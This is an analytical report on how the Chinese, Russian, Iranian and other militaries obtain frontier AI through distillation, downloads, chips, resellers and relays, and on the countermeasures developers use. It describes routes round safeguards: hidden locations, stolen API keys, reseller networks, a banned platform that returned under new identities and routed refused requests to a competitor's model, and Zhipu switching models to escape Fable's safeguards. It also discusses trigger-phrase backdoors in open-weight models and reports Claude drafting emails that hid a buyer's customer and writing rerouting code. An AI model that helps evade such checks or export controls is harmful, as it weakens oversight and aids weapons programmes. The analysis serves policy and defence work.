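Xian's argument works well against the idea that Moonshot built all of K3 from Fable. It is weaker against the idea of a late round of training on Fable's answers, and it depends on when Moonshot first got access to Fable. Lambert thinks Fable probably came too late to affect K3, while Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks distillation from Claude, "likely largely from Fable", explains some of K3 but nothing close to all of it. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI and criticised K3's release, also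 conceded that distillation could not account for its performance, according to Li Yutong.

Mowshowitz notes that K3's early score on an index of general capability was exactly on the trend for Chinese models. A sudden boost from Fable should have put it above the trend. But the trend could reflect years of distillation, so the score is evidence against a boost from Fable, not against distillation from American models in general.

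Moonshot very probably trained Kimi models on Claude's answers, but little public evidence supports the claim that K3 owes its abilities to Fable. Anthropic's September report describes Moonshot collecting reasoning from Claude Opus to train its models, and the only company it describes as trying Fable is Zhipu. Some of the 23 million exchanges must also have come too late for K3, since the count runs to the end of July.

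### What PLA units have asked for

Most of the 338 repeat winners in CSET's contract data were firms without declared state ownership, which shows how easily commercial technology can reach the PLA. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) drew on a second CSET dataset of more than 9,000 AI-related PLA requests for bids from 2023 and 2024. Most of the requests it examined had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments and prototypes. None was for a major weapons system.

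The 9,000 requests cover robots, virtual reality and data storage as well as language models. Probasco and colleagues did not count them by technique because many were vague or combined several techniques. The data end in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1, the model that made the company famous.

The best counts for 2025 concern DeepSeek. Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders that indicated its use and only one that mentioned Qwen, according to the Taipei Times. Cheung and Lau found dozens of procurement documents over six months that explicitly called for tools based on DeepSeek. That is a small number for a platform with around 25,000 notices a day, though most of those presumably have nothing to do with AI.

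Later work gives more detail on individual requests. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick's April 2026 article for CSET, describes several. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises those in the House report. The table lists the requests that have a date.

| Date | What the PLA wanted | Models named | Source |
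|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model to adapt and run on a military office network | GLM | IANS |
| March 2025 | A training network for cyber operations | DeepSeek and others | McFaul and Bresnick |
| May 2025 | Electromagnetic and infrared modelling | DeepSeek-70B, Qwen-32B | McFaul and Bresnick |
| August 2025 | Translation, information extraction, document drafting, flight-path analysis and image comparison | DeepSeek | McFaul and Bresnick |
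| January 2026 | Servers for a command information system | DeepSeek, Qwen | IANS |
| May, probably 2026 | Software development and AI agents on an internal network | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax | IANS |
| 2 July, probably 2026 | Writing and checking medical records, advice on treatment | DeepSeek or Qwen | IANS |
| 10 July, probably 2026 | A training network for cyber operations | DeepSeek | IANS |

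The requests for DeepSeek range from hospital paperwork to command. McFaul and Bresnick mention undated requests to use it in a system to control groups of unmanned vehicles and in tools for propaganda and "psychological attack".

The May notice connects the two halves of the chain most closely, because it names models from four companies and Anthropic accuses all four. It also suggests that the PLA no longer depends on one preferred model family. A buyer that considers four model families usable for the same job would lose little if one of them became worse.

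But the notices rarely identify a version. A unit that asked for DeepSeek in August 2025 could not have received a model that learned from Claude in July 2026. If the May notice dates from 2026, it also came before Kimi K3. The large volumes in Anthropic's September report can only have helped models that the PLA obtained later.

### Who supplies the models, and do they work?

Cheung and Lau found that private contractors won most of the contracts for DeepSeek-based tools. Anyone can download the model, so a procurement notice that names DeepSeek does not show that the company itself supplied anything. The US State Department told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations, but these procurement records do not show that.

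One of the biggest contracts went to Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology, a private firm that promotes its use of Huawei chips. Cheung and Lau describe its defence contracts as being for AI hardware, so a "DeepSeek contract" may largely be an order for servers. In February 2026, a notice on the PLA's procurement platform barred the firm from military contracts for a year because it had falsified bid documents.

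There is less evidence of use than of purchases. NORINCO unveiled a military vehicle "powered by DeepSeek" in February 2025, but a manufacturer's launch does not show that any unit has the vehicle in service. A senior engineer at AVIC's Shenyang aircraft design institute said in 2025 that their team was using DeepSeek in aeronautical research. The claim is credible but belongs on the second rung.

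Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that a system using DeepSeek assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. Reuters could not verify the claim. That speed amounts to more than 200 scenarios a second, so ordinary simulation software probably did most of the calculation.

PLA specialists have doubts too. Cheung and Lau cite a paper from the Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy that considers R1 too large for small unmanned vehicles. The same discussion recommends the "more compact" V3 but warns that it reasons less well and sometimes produces dangerous suggestions, such as assigning targets too aggressively. But R1 and V3 have the same number of parameters, so neither would fit on a small drone. In evaluations, defence institutes also found delays and results that they could not reliably reproduce on a poor network.

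### One cyber range or two?

The March 2025 and July notices in the table may belong to the same project. Both concern a cyber range, a closed network where people practise attacking and defending computers, and both require DeepSeek to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". McFaul and Bresnick link the March notice to a unit in Anhui Province and name the project as the "Cybersecurity Professional Capability Generation Support System". IANS gives no place or project name for the 10 July notice. It also omits the year, but it gives the year for older notices, so the July notice is probably from 2026.

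If both dates are correct, these are two documents, though their shared wording makes a common origin likely. The unit may have repeated a request that failed the first time, or another unit may have copied its specification. Alternatively, one account may have the wrong date.

Neither account gives a notice number, so it will be hard to check whether both describe the same project. Probasco and colleagues also say the requests they collected are no longer online, and they do not cite individual documents because of their sensitivity. Until someone publishes both notices, it is safer to count one project than two. Neither notice is evidence of a real attack, and the House committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

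### Zhipu and the Cyberspace Force

The Zhipu case comes closest to a complete chain from an American model to the PLA. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's researchers had American models solve security exercises and grade the answers before the company released GLM 5.3. They first tried Fable, but its safeguards spoiled the results, so they switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model.

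In September 2026 an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws) about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. The timing is consistent with distillation having helped, but Zhipu also had public vulnerability data and its own training methods. Nobody outside the company knows how much each contributed.

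The PLA had wanted GLM since at least October 2024. The House committees also report that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The bureau's work is thought to include intercepting signals, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. The committees have "moderate confidence" that the visits indicate a channel between the bureau and the company, but IANS notes that they do not say what the visitors discussed.

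The PLA would not need to visit Zhipu just to get an open-weight model. Visits would make more sense if the bureau wanted technical support, a special version or access before release. They could also have been about Zhipu's own security or ordinary sales. The public evidence about the visits shows contact between the company and the PLA's cyber force, but does not show that Zhipu transferred a model. The House report's classified annex may contain better evidence.

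### American chips

McFaul and Bresnick also argue, separately from distillation, that many of the Chinese models the PLA requests, including DeepSeek's, were trained on American-designed chips. This is well established, because DeepSeek itself reported training V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. A developer can replace Claude's answers with other training examples more easily than it can replace thousands of chips, so the PLA probably relies more on American hardware than on the outputs of American models.

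PLA units also ask for the chips directly. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, including these:

- In July 2024 a unit wanted 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer from a supplier that could provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips.
- In May 2025 a research laboratory wanted sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China, for the electromagnetic and infrared modelling in the table.
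- In July 2025 another request asked for a server with Nvidia H20 chips to run simulations.

The "DeepSeek-70B" in the May 2025 request is almost certainly the Llama-based model that CETC used for its battle reports. If so, the laboratory wanted to run a partly American model with a Chinese name on American chips. Sixteen H100s are enough to run or fine-tune such a model, but far too few to train a new frontier model.

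Patents provide similar evidence. Reuters counted 35 applications over two years in which academics at the National University of Defense Technology and the Seven Sons universities referred to Nvidia's A100, and 15 that cited Huawei's Ascend chips. In June 2025 the PLA Rocket Force University of Engineering also filed a patent for a target-detection system trained on A100s.

The requests show that some PLA units want American chips, at least for research, although Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on them and does not need them. The requests do not show how many chips arrived, and McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot judge the scale of use. Reuters could not tell whether the chips in the patents predated the American restrictions.

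Nvidia also argues that small numbers of old, second-hand chips add nothing new. That is plausible for national military power, but less plausible for a single laboratory that needs sixteen chips. Many PLA notices now require Chinese technology, so demand for American chips may fall.

### When a Chinese service passes the request to Claude

Some military users seem to have reached Claude without knowing it. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Both companies also kept exchanges for training.

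One Moonshot customer, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the PLA, loaded surveillance records about a single person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. The records came from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside PLA facilities and institutes connected with CETC. Anthropic gives no grounds for the PLA link beyond this description. The camera locations fit a military security office, and Probasco and colleagues found that the PLA had requested surveillance of its own installations. But the locations would also fit the police or a security contractor.

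In the DeepSeek case, an IT operator was working with data from a Russian government agency associated with the Ministry of Defence. The requests exposed working login details for a Russian government database. Anthropic does not say whether the operator belonged to the agency or what the work was for, so the case is evidence that defence data leaked but does not establish that the work was a Russian military project. DeepSeek also relayed requests from engineers building a case-management system for a Chinese police force.

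These cases differ from the rest of the chain because the customers received an American model's answers directly, rather than using a Chinese model trained on those answers. The customers thought they were using Kimi or DeepSeek, so the cases are not evidence that the PLA or the Russian ministry preferred Claude. The Chinese companies may have wanted better answers, more training data or more capacity. Moonshot paused new consumer subscriptions within days of K3's launch because demand had nearly reached the limit of its computers, according to Li Yutong.

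The relays also exposed their customers' data to an American company that shares its findings with the US government. A model on a closed network cannot leak data this way. The PLA unit that asked for four Chinese model families in May required all of them to work without internet access.

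## Do other armed forces do the same, and does it run both ways?

Russia's armed forces seem to get foreign AI mainly by downloading it. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, an April 2026 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that Russia is not competing in frontier AI and that its developers instead build government and military applications on existing open-weight models, including Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek.

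### Llama in a Russian command system

The most specific example is Svod, a system meant to give Russian commanders one picture of the battlefield from satellites, drones and reconnaissance reports. According to Asia Times, research institutes of the Russian Ministry of Defence developed it with civilian engineers. They chose Astra Linux, a Russian operating system, to reduce dependence on Western software, but adapted Llama and the French model Mistral to process written intelligence reports.

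Svod also uses YOLO, a common program for detecting objects in images, which is not a frontier model because it does only that one job. Qwen and DeepSeek are general-purpose models, but they come from China, which is Russia's partner rather than its rival. Llama and Mistral qualify as frontier models from rivals because they come from two NATO countries.

The ministry's role ties Svod firmly to the military, and a command system that contains Llama belongs on at least the fourth rung of the ladder. If units rely on its language models on duty, it would be on the sixth, higher than any documented Chinese use of an American model. We can't tell whether they do from an account of how engineers designed the system.

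CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* describes the same mixture more widely. Russian forces are replacing foreign tools such as the map app AlpineQuest and the chat service Discord with domestic ones, while their military AI still relies heavily on foreign open-weight models. These practices are broadly compatible because Discord's American owner can read messages and close accounts, but Meta can't monitor or shut off a copy of Llama on a Russian server.

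### The drone-swarm freelancers

The evidence on closed models comes mostly from Anthropic's September 2026 report. GTG-27005 was a small team in Russia that used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write software for a swarm of explosive drones. The team opened its accounts between late 2025 and early 2026 and began the project in mid-May. Anthropic describes a design in which the drones could choose targets, including people, and attack without a human decision.

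The team tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards, which puts the project on the fourth rung. Anthropic reports no test flight and no finished drone. *Anthropic report* (Basu, 2026), an Axios article, refers to "Russian drones designed to select human targets", which makes the project sound further along than it was.

Anthropic judged that the team were freelancers doing both civilian and military work. The team used eight of its nine accounts only for ordinary freelance jobs. Anthropic also found ties to a regional university with a research centre associated with the Russian Academy of Sciences. The team claimed funding from the Ministry of Defence and two other state bodies, the Advanced Research Foundation and the National Technology Initiative. Anthropic could not verify any of this, and freelancers looking for work have reason to exaggerate their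 connections.

It is much clearer which side the team meant to help in the war than who its customer was. The team trained an image classifier on Ukrainian combat footage, set it to treat Russian equipment as friendly and repeatedly used a point in Ukraine's Donetsk Oblast for demonstration strikes. It could have done this whether it already had a ministry contract or only hoped to win one. The link to the military is stronger in the Chinese air-defence case, where account data pointed to a PLA academy.

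The design also included a small language model on the drone. Anthropic does not name that model, but the team must have been able to run it without a foreign company's servers. The ban therefore took away the team's programming assistant but did not affect the onboard model.

### The buyer at a Moscow design bureau

In GTG-27006, a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau, a type of engineering organisation common in the Russian arms industry, used Claude to find suppliers and write purchasing documents. The case involved no weapons software. The goods sought included German instruments for measuring magnetic fields, several thousand wafers for solar cells used in space, and oxygen systems for aircrews. The manager also had a contract to build a hospital for a unit of the National Guard, Russia's internal security force.

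Claude drafted emails that concealed the final customer. It also drafted briefings in which the manager told the director that the purchases would evade European trade controls. Claude and other software collected prices for about 40 items per tender and merged them into spreadsheets, work a clerk would otherwise do.

For some orders the manager cited contracts with Russian government and defence customers. For others Anthropic could not confirm a defence connection, and the manager claimed that the magnetic instruments were for biomedical work. The case belongs on the second rung, as help with research and paperwork. Such help may still matter to an arms maker under sanctions, which can have more trouble finding imported parts than programmers. It is also hard to detect, as Anthropic acknowledges, because a request for a price quotation looks the same whoever sends it, so other buyers have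 probably gone unnoticed.

### Russian intelligence

An older case has a firmer link to the Russian armed forces. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly reported that Forest Blizzard, a hacking group from Russian military intelligence, had asked OpenAI's models about satellite communications and radar imaging. Microsoft thought the questions might relate to conventional military operations in Ukraine. This is second-rung use by an identified military service, but nothing public shows what the group did with the answers.

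The spies who used Claude to steal a drone's vision software were probably not soldiers. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) notes that Western agencies attribute the group, Midnight Blizzard, to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, which is separate from the armed forces. The operators spent several days taking the stolen software apart and recovered a parts list, the maker's suppliers and details of an unannounced product. A Chinese defence writer wanted similar information about a microwave weapon, but from public sources. The Russian defence data that DeepSeek passed to Claude adds little evidence of military use, because nobody has established what that work was for.

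### Iran and North Korea

GTG-30005 had the clearest military purpose of the Iran-linked cases. The user compiled handbooks on US naval forces from public material: names of US personnel in military photo captions, identifiers broadcast by ships and aircraft, and websites that revealed naval movements. The user also had Claude catalogue known security flaws in communications and control equipment used on ships.

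Claude helped assemble scattered information and write a program that could do so repeatedly. Anthropic does not report that anyone used the handbooks in an attack or that a military unit received them. The same account was also used to build software for Iranian state systems, including part of a domestic surveillance platform. The user was therefore more likely a state contractor or employee than an amateur, but the Iranian navy's involvement is a guess.

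In a separate case, Anthropic had "high confidence" that two units were associated with Iranian paramilitary and domestic security bodies. Together they held 16 accounts, and one belonged to an organisation that claimed to have monitored and profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year. The link to an armed organisation is strong, but the work was domestic repression. No public Iranian case yet combines an identified military unit with a clearly military task.

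None of Anthropic's six weapons cases comes from North Korea. The February 2024 disclosure described a North Korean group that used OpenAI's models to find experts and organisations focused on defence and the country's nuclear programme. In February 2026 Google reported that another group, which poses as corporate recruiters, had used Gemini to research defence companies and their jobs and salaries. The United States attributes much North Korean hacking to the Reconnaissance General Bureau, a military intelligence agency, so soldiers may well have sent some of these requests. But both groups were preparing to deceive people and break into computers, and neither disclosure describes a weapon or a battle plan.

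A non-state group in northern Yemen got further with weapons than any of these users. It ran three missile and rocket programmes, using separate copies of Claude to write code, do research and review work.

### American defence users and Chinese models

The best-known incident in the other direction is minor. Bloomberg reported in January 2025 that Pentagon employees had used DeepSeek's chatbot on their work computers for at least two days before the department moved to block it. They used the company's own service, which sent their questions to servers in China. This is weak evidence of military adoption, since these were office workers trying a newly famous chatbot.

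There is much less evidence of American defence projects built on Qwen or DeepSeek weights than of civilian use. The House committees' joint report of November 2026 examines Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. Cursor is the most likely of these to bring a Chinese model into defence work, because a contractor's programmers might use it without knowing which model it is running. This is plausible, but nobody has documented a case.

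The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee found that much American use of Chinese models is hard to track, so the lack of known defence cases is weak evidence that there are none. Still, the US military needs Chinese models less than the PLA needs American ones, because it buys Gemini and Grok by contract and Meta has allowed it to use Llama since 2024. Its contractors have more reason to use Chinese models, because the committees found no American open-weight model that matches them on both price and performance.

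The two directions also differ in who forbids the use. Claude's American developer forbids PLA institutes to use it, while the Chinese government does not seem to mind. Chinese developers publish their model weights for almost anyone to use, but the US government forbids its armed forces to use them.

### What the American bans cover

The main ban is section 1532 of the annual defence act for fiscal year 2026, which Congress passed in December 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* says it bars the Defense Department from using or buying AI from DeepSeek, from its parent company High Flyer, or from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), a guide by the law firm WilmerHale, adds that contractors may not use such systems either. The defence secretary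 can grant case-by-case waivers for research, training, evaluation and some national security work, such as counterintelligence, so a researcher could get permission to test Qwen for weaknesses. Section 6604 sets a similar rule for intelligence agencies.

Lawyers describe the reach of section 1532 somewhat differently. Freshfields, another law firm, says it mainly targets DeepSeek and High Flyer, but that contractors must also check the origin and ownership of other AI they use on defence and intelligence contracts. According to AGORA, a database of AI legislation, the definitions also cover companies on certain government lists or under foreign influence. The law does not seem to name Alibaba's Qwen, but on the Congressional Research Service's reading, Qwen would be off limits simply because it is Chinese.

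A second ban covers civilian agencies. Nagle (2026), in *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*, reported in October that the Department of Homeland Security had ordered them in July to remove DeepSeek. The order also covers other companies' products developed with DeepSeek, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). It exempts national security systems, and agencies can ask for exceptions. It does not apply to the Pentagon, and DeepSeek is the only Chinese developer it targets.

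Both bans depend on someone knowing which model a product contains. A supplier can fine-tune a Chinese model, give it an English name and sell it to another supplier, who may never learn where it came from. Section 1532 presumably also bars American forces from using DeepSeek-R1-70B because DeepSeek made it, even though it is based on Llama, an American model.

The House report recommends barring models developed in China from federal contract work. This would add little to section 1532 for defence contractors, but it would matter more to companies that work for civilian agencies and use Qwen or Kimi, which the order against DeepSeek does not cover. The committees also want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and other components inside a product, because a contractor could otherwise break the rule unknowingly. They base their argument on the precedent of Huawei and ZTE, whose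 telecoms equipment Congress spent $5 billion removing from American networks after years of warnings. Models are harder to find than that equipment because they may have been renamed and built into other products.

### Who can watch, and who can cut off

The developer of a closed model can see what a military user sends it. Anthropic could see which sources the Iranian user relied on for the naval handbooks, and it passed what it learned to government authorities. For Iran, that could be worse than losing the account, because the US Navy could now check what its own photo captions and public websites reveal. Basu describes AI companies as "unlikely intelligence agencies" for this reason. But they see only what users send them, and they may act late. The Russian drone team could have worked for up to three months before the ban.

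No developer can watch or switch off the copy of Llama in Svod, but the user of an open-weight model has to worry about what the developer may have put into it. Nobody can read a model's parameters as an engineer reads source code, and a model could behave well in every test but differently when a prompt contains some rare phrase. A coding model that wrote slightly weaker code for military projects would be very hard to catch. The House committees found that Chinese models can differ in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. This is a reason to test the models carefully, but it doesn't show that a Chinese developer has sabotaged a published model. Sabotage would also be risky for China, since PLA units and Chinese companies download the same weights.

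Dependence on an open-weight model builds up slowly. The downloaded copy keeps working, but the user needs the developer's next release to stay current. According to the House report, some Chinese developers now require their biggest business users to request individual terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to the country's strongest models. If such limits took effect, an American contractor that had built its products around Qwen would have to switch models or fall behind. Russia would face the same problem if Western developers stopped publishing strong models, though it could turn to Chinese ones.

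A Chinese model can carry either set of risks, depending on how people access it. The Pentagon employees who tried DeepSeek's chatbot let a Chinese company see their questions. If they had run the weights on an American server, the company would have seen nothing, but they would have downloaded any hidden behaviour along with the weights. Section 1532 covers both, although blocking a website is much easier than finding every derivative of a model.

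### How far the Chinese pattern extends

Russia, like China, downloads rivals' open-weight models and adapts them for military work, and one Russian system may be more advanced than ChatBIT. People doing military work in Russia and Iran also use closed American models in violation of the developers' rules, but the evidence that their armed forces direct them is weaker than in the best-supported Chinese cases.

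Distillation looks more distinctively Chinese. There is no well-documented case of another country's military researchers training a model on the answers of a closed American one. Russia may have little need for distillation, since it can download good models that others have trained. Iran and North Korea can do the same.

The comparison is lopsided, though, because researchers have studied China much more closely. Cheung reviewed dozens of Chinese papers, and CSET collected thousands of PLA requests for bids. The public record on Russia is mainly studies of particular systems and a few company disclosures, and the record on Iran and North Korea is almost entirely company disclosures. Much of what is known about closed models comes from a single Anthropic report, which, as Martin points out, gives no overall figures for misuse. Its three Chinese weapons cases and two Russian ones are therefore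 almost no evidence of which country uses Claude more.

The American side may become easier to study. Contractors that have to check where their models come from will need to record what they find, and auditors or Congress could ask to see those records.

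## How do barred users reach closed models, and what do developers do about it?

Five of the six weapons cases that Anthropic published in September 2026 came from China and Russia, where the company does not offer Claude. Barred users reach closed models by five main routes, which differ in who can see the real user and who could refuse them access.

| Route | Who can see the real user | Who could refuse service |
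|---|---|---|
| An account that hides its location | Possibly nobody; the developer sees the requests but a false location | The developer |
| A reseller | Often the reseller; the developer sees only the reseller's accounts | The reseller, or the developer once it recognises the accounts |
| Stolen credentials | Possibly nobody; the developer sees a legitimate customer | The developer, or the victim by cancelling the credentials |
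| A platform built on a partner's service | The platform; the partner may see only the platform | The platform, the partner and sometimes the developer |
| Bought transcripts | The seller | Only the seller |

One person or a small team can reach a closed model by hiding their location. The Russian drone team and the buyer at the Moscow design bureau both did this. The likely Chinese users in OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026), who wanted comments and cartoons criticising American technology policy, did too. Anthropic does not say how each of its three Chinese defence users got an account.

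Resellers serve a much larger market. According to CNAS, the leading reseller of Claude access has completed more than 50,000 transactions, and one network ran over 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Many customers want help with coding or translation, so a weapons engineer's requests would arrive mixed in with theirs. The engineer also takes a risk, because resellers can often read what they forward, and some sell the exchanges. The Chinese developer MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company, apparently to collect training data.

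Stolen credentials make a barred user look like a legitimate customer. In one non-military case, Anthropic found that suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters used a stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In another, in December 2024, Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. CNAS notes that the named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom.

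Partner services are mostly legitimate, which makes them harder to police. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer other developers' models through their clouds. When someone uses Claude on Amazon's main AI service, the request goes to Amazon, which promises not to share questions or answers with the model's developer. A software company can build its own product on Amazon's service, so the people typing the questions are the software company's customers rather than Amazon's. Routing services, which offer many developers' models through one connection, can put another company between the user and the developer by sending requests under their own credentials. CNAS points out that routing services hold the records that would identify the user but have no obligation to share them.

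A barred user can buy transcripts of a closed model's answers without contacting the developer, so the developer has no account of the buyer's to close. SenseTime got Claude's answers this way. Transcripts are useful mainly as training data, though, because the buyer can't ask the model new questions.

### Who may have an account

The simplest barrier is a list of supported countries. OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* and Google's list for its Gemini API both leave out mainland China, Hong Kong, Russia, Iran and North Korea. OpenAI may suspend customers who use its API in an unlisted place or offer access to people there. But both lists include Yemen, so neither would have blocked the Yemeni rocket builders by location. Google also suggests that people in unlisted places try its cloud platform, Vertex AI, so its list covers only one way into Gemini.

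Country lists also failed to stop Chinese companies from using Claude through subsidiaries in countries where it was available. Anthropic tried to close this gap in September 2025. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars organisations whose ownership puts them under the control of an unsupported region, wherever they operate. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned by companies based in such regions, whether directly or indirectly, such as through a holding company. The general wording about control may also cover some firms below 50%. The rule does little to stop a researcher with a personal account, or a manufacturer that claims to be American, as the anti-torpedo user did.

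These rules matter only if the company enforces them. China was already not on OpenAI's list of supported countries in June 2024, when the company told developers there that it would start blocking their API traffic. Caixin's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024) gives the start date as 9 July. Alibaba and Zhipu encouraged the affected developers to switch to their products, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. Microsoft said eligible customers in China could still use OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, according to OODA Loop.

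The Chinese papers are poor evidence that the block failed, because the work they describe may predate it. Li and colleagues at Xidian University submitted their GPT-3.5 experiments three months before the block began, and other papers from 2024 and 2025 may describe work just as old. Anthropic's 2026 cases are much better evidence that location checks let some barred users through.

### What the terms forbid

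OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "weapons development, procurement, or use", including conventional weapons. They also prohibit national security and intelligence work that OpenAI has not approved. The company can grant exceptions to particular partners, so it may still work with armed forces it approves. The new version also requires prior approval for any service that gives other people direct access to OpenAI's models. An unapproved reseller therefore breaks the rules even if all its customers are in permitted countries.

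Anthropic's usage policy bans the design and development of weapons. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans illegal activity, violence and attempts to get around safety filters, but it has no clause on weapons or armed forces. A PLA engineer in Beijing who used Gemini to write radar-jamming software would break Google's location rules, but it is less clear whether an engineer doing the same work in a permitted country would break any rule. Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for violations, according to the policy's help page, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*.

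Written bans are useful mainly because they give a developer grounds to close an account without proving that the user broke a law, but they don't prevent access by themselves.

### Identity checks

Anthropic now asks some users to prove who they are. Its *Identity verification on Claude* requires a physical government-issued photo ID, sometimes a live selfie, and, for an organisation, a legal name, address and registration number. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images. Signs of resale, or of use from a country such as China, Russia or Iran, can trigger the check, and Anthropic bans accounts that fail it. According to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, the company also asks some users for government ID and makes no exceptions.

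Identity checks should cause the most trouble for resellers, because a network with thousands of accounts needs thousands of convincing identities. They are weaker against a lone weapons engineer, whose passport doesn't show who employs them.

### Classifiers

A classifier here is an automated filter that checks exchanges between a user and a model for forbidden subjects. It can block a request before the user gets an answer. Anthropic says it has recently added classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development, but it has not published results for them.

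Anthropic's older biology filters give a better idea of what classifiers can do. In one case, a researcher in an unsupported region exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. Filters on the stronger models blocked this kind of work, so all of it took place on Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic estimates that Claude's help was mainly clerical, which is a useful result even though the researcher kept access for several weeks.

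After Fable's safeguards frustrated staff at Zhipu, they picked two other American models because they thought those had weaker safeguards. Classifiers can therefore push determined users to other models without stopping them. Diverting users this way helps a lot if the alternatives are much less capable, but very little if another company offers an equally good model with weaker safeguards.

### Investigations and bans

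Anthropic found at least four of the six weapons cases through internal investigations into suspected weapons development. Investigators can combine flagged content with account data, as they did in the air-defence case, to catch activity that a filter would miss. But they often catch it late. The air-defence suite had reached its twelfth version before the ban, and the Yemeni group had already built an offline simulation toolkit that works without Claude.

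Distillation is easier to spot because it needs many requests. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Anthropic tries to trace such traffic to an organisation and act against the whole operation, since banning accounts one at a time achieves little. Even so, when Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. A search for unusual volume would probably have missed the Russian drone team, which had only nine accounts.

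Resellers plan for bans, and CNAS found one that lists "ban cost" among its operating expenses. Bans raise such a reseller's prices and interrupt its service, but barred users can still buy access through it. The higher prices and interruptions are a much greater burden for a company that wants millions of answers than for a laboratory that wants a few thousand.

### The platform that came back

Anthropic's most detailed account of a failed ban concerns a platform for life scientists. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute, and Anthropic decided to investigate.

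Anthropic found a platform serving dozens of researchers, some with ties to military institutions, in countries where it offers no service. The platform disguised where its traffic came from and reached Claude through a service that kept no record of the content. The platform's developers also used resellers and accounts under false identities, and they had built a fallback that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic does not name the countries, so this may not be a Chinese case.

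Anthropic banned all the accounts it had linked to the platform, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed governments and the other AI companies affected. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was developing the platform on ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. Claude wrote much of the code for sending refused requests elsewhere. The researchers continued to reach Claude through partner companies that store no content. Claude also helped edit write-ups of the research described in the original application.

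The classifier blocked every exchange connected with the original request, and the investigators identified the platform behind it. But the ban failed because it only closed accounts, and the operator still had the customers, the software and a supply of new identities.

Anthropic may also have been lucky to find the platform, because the blocked request would normally have gone through the service that kept no content, leaving investigators much less to examine.

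### Sharing between companies

Banned users can move to another developer's model, and many already use several. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it was increasingly seeing this, and described a likely Russian influence operation that had returned after earlier action against it. Anthropic says it informs other developers when it finds that a weapons developer has also used their platforms, but it does not report what those companies did with the information.

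A more regular channel is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information there to stop Chinese competitors copying their models. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), which relays the report, objects that this was not among the forum's stated purposes and that the companies are protecting their investments. The companies do have an obvious commercial motive. The sharing Bloomberg described was about distillation, and there is much less public evidence that developers regularly share information about military users.

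In June 2026, CNAS noted two further weaknesses. xAI, the maker of Grok, was not a member of the forum. American companies were also unsure how much they could share without breaching competition law or the Stored Communications Act, which restricts what providers may disclose about their customers. If a user spreads requests across several companies, each sees only some of them, and the companies cannot freely combine what they see.

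### Defence work that looks ordinary

Anthropic says the users in its four weapons-development cases split their work across many sessions to hide its purpose. But a large software project tends to break into ordinary-looking pieces even when nobody is hiding its purpose. Code that calculates how radio waves travel could belong to a mobile network, and code that schedules flights could belong to an airline. Purchasing is just as hard to judge, as the Moscow buyer's price requests showed.

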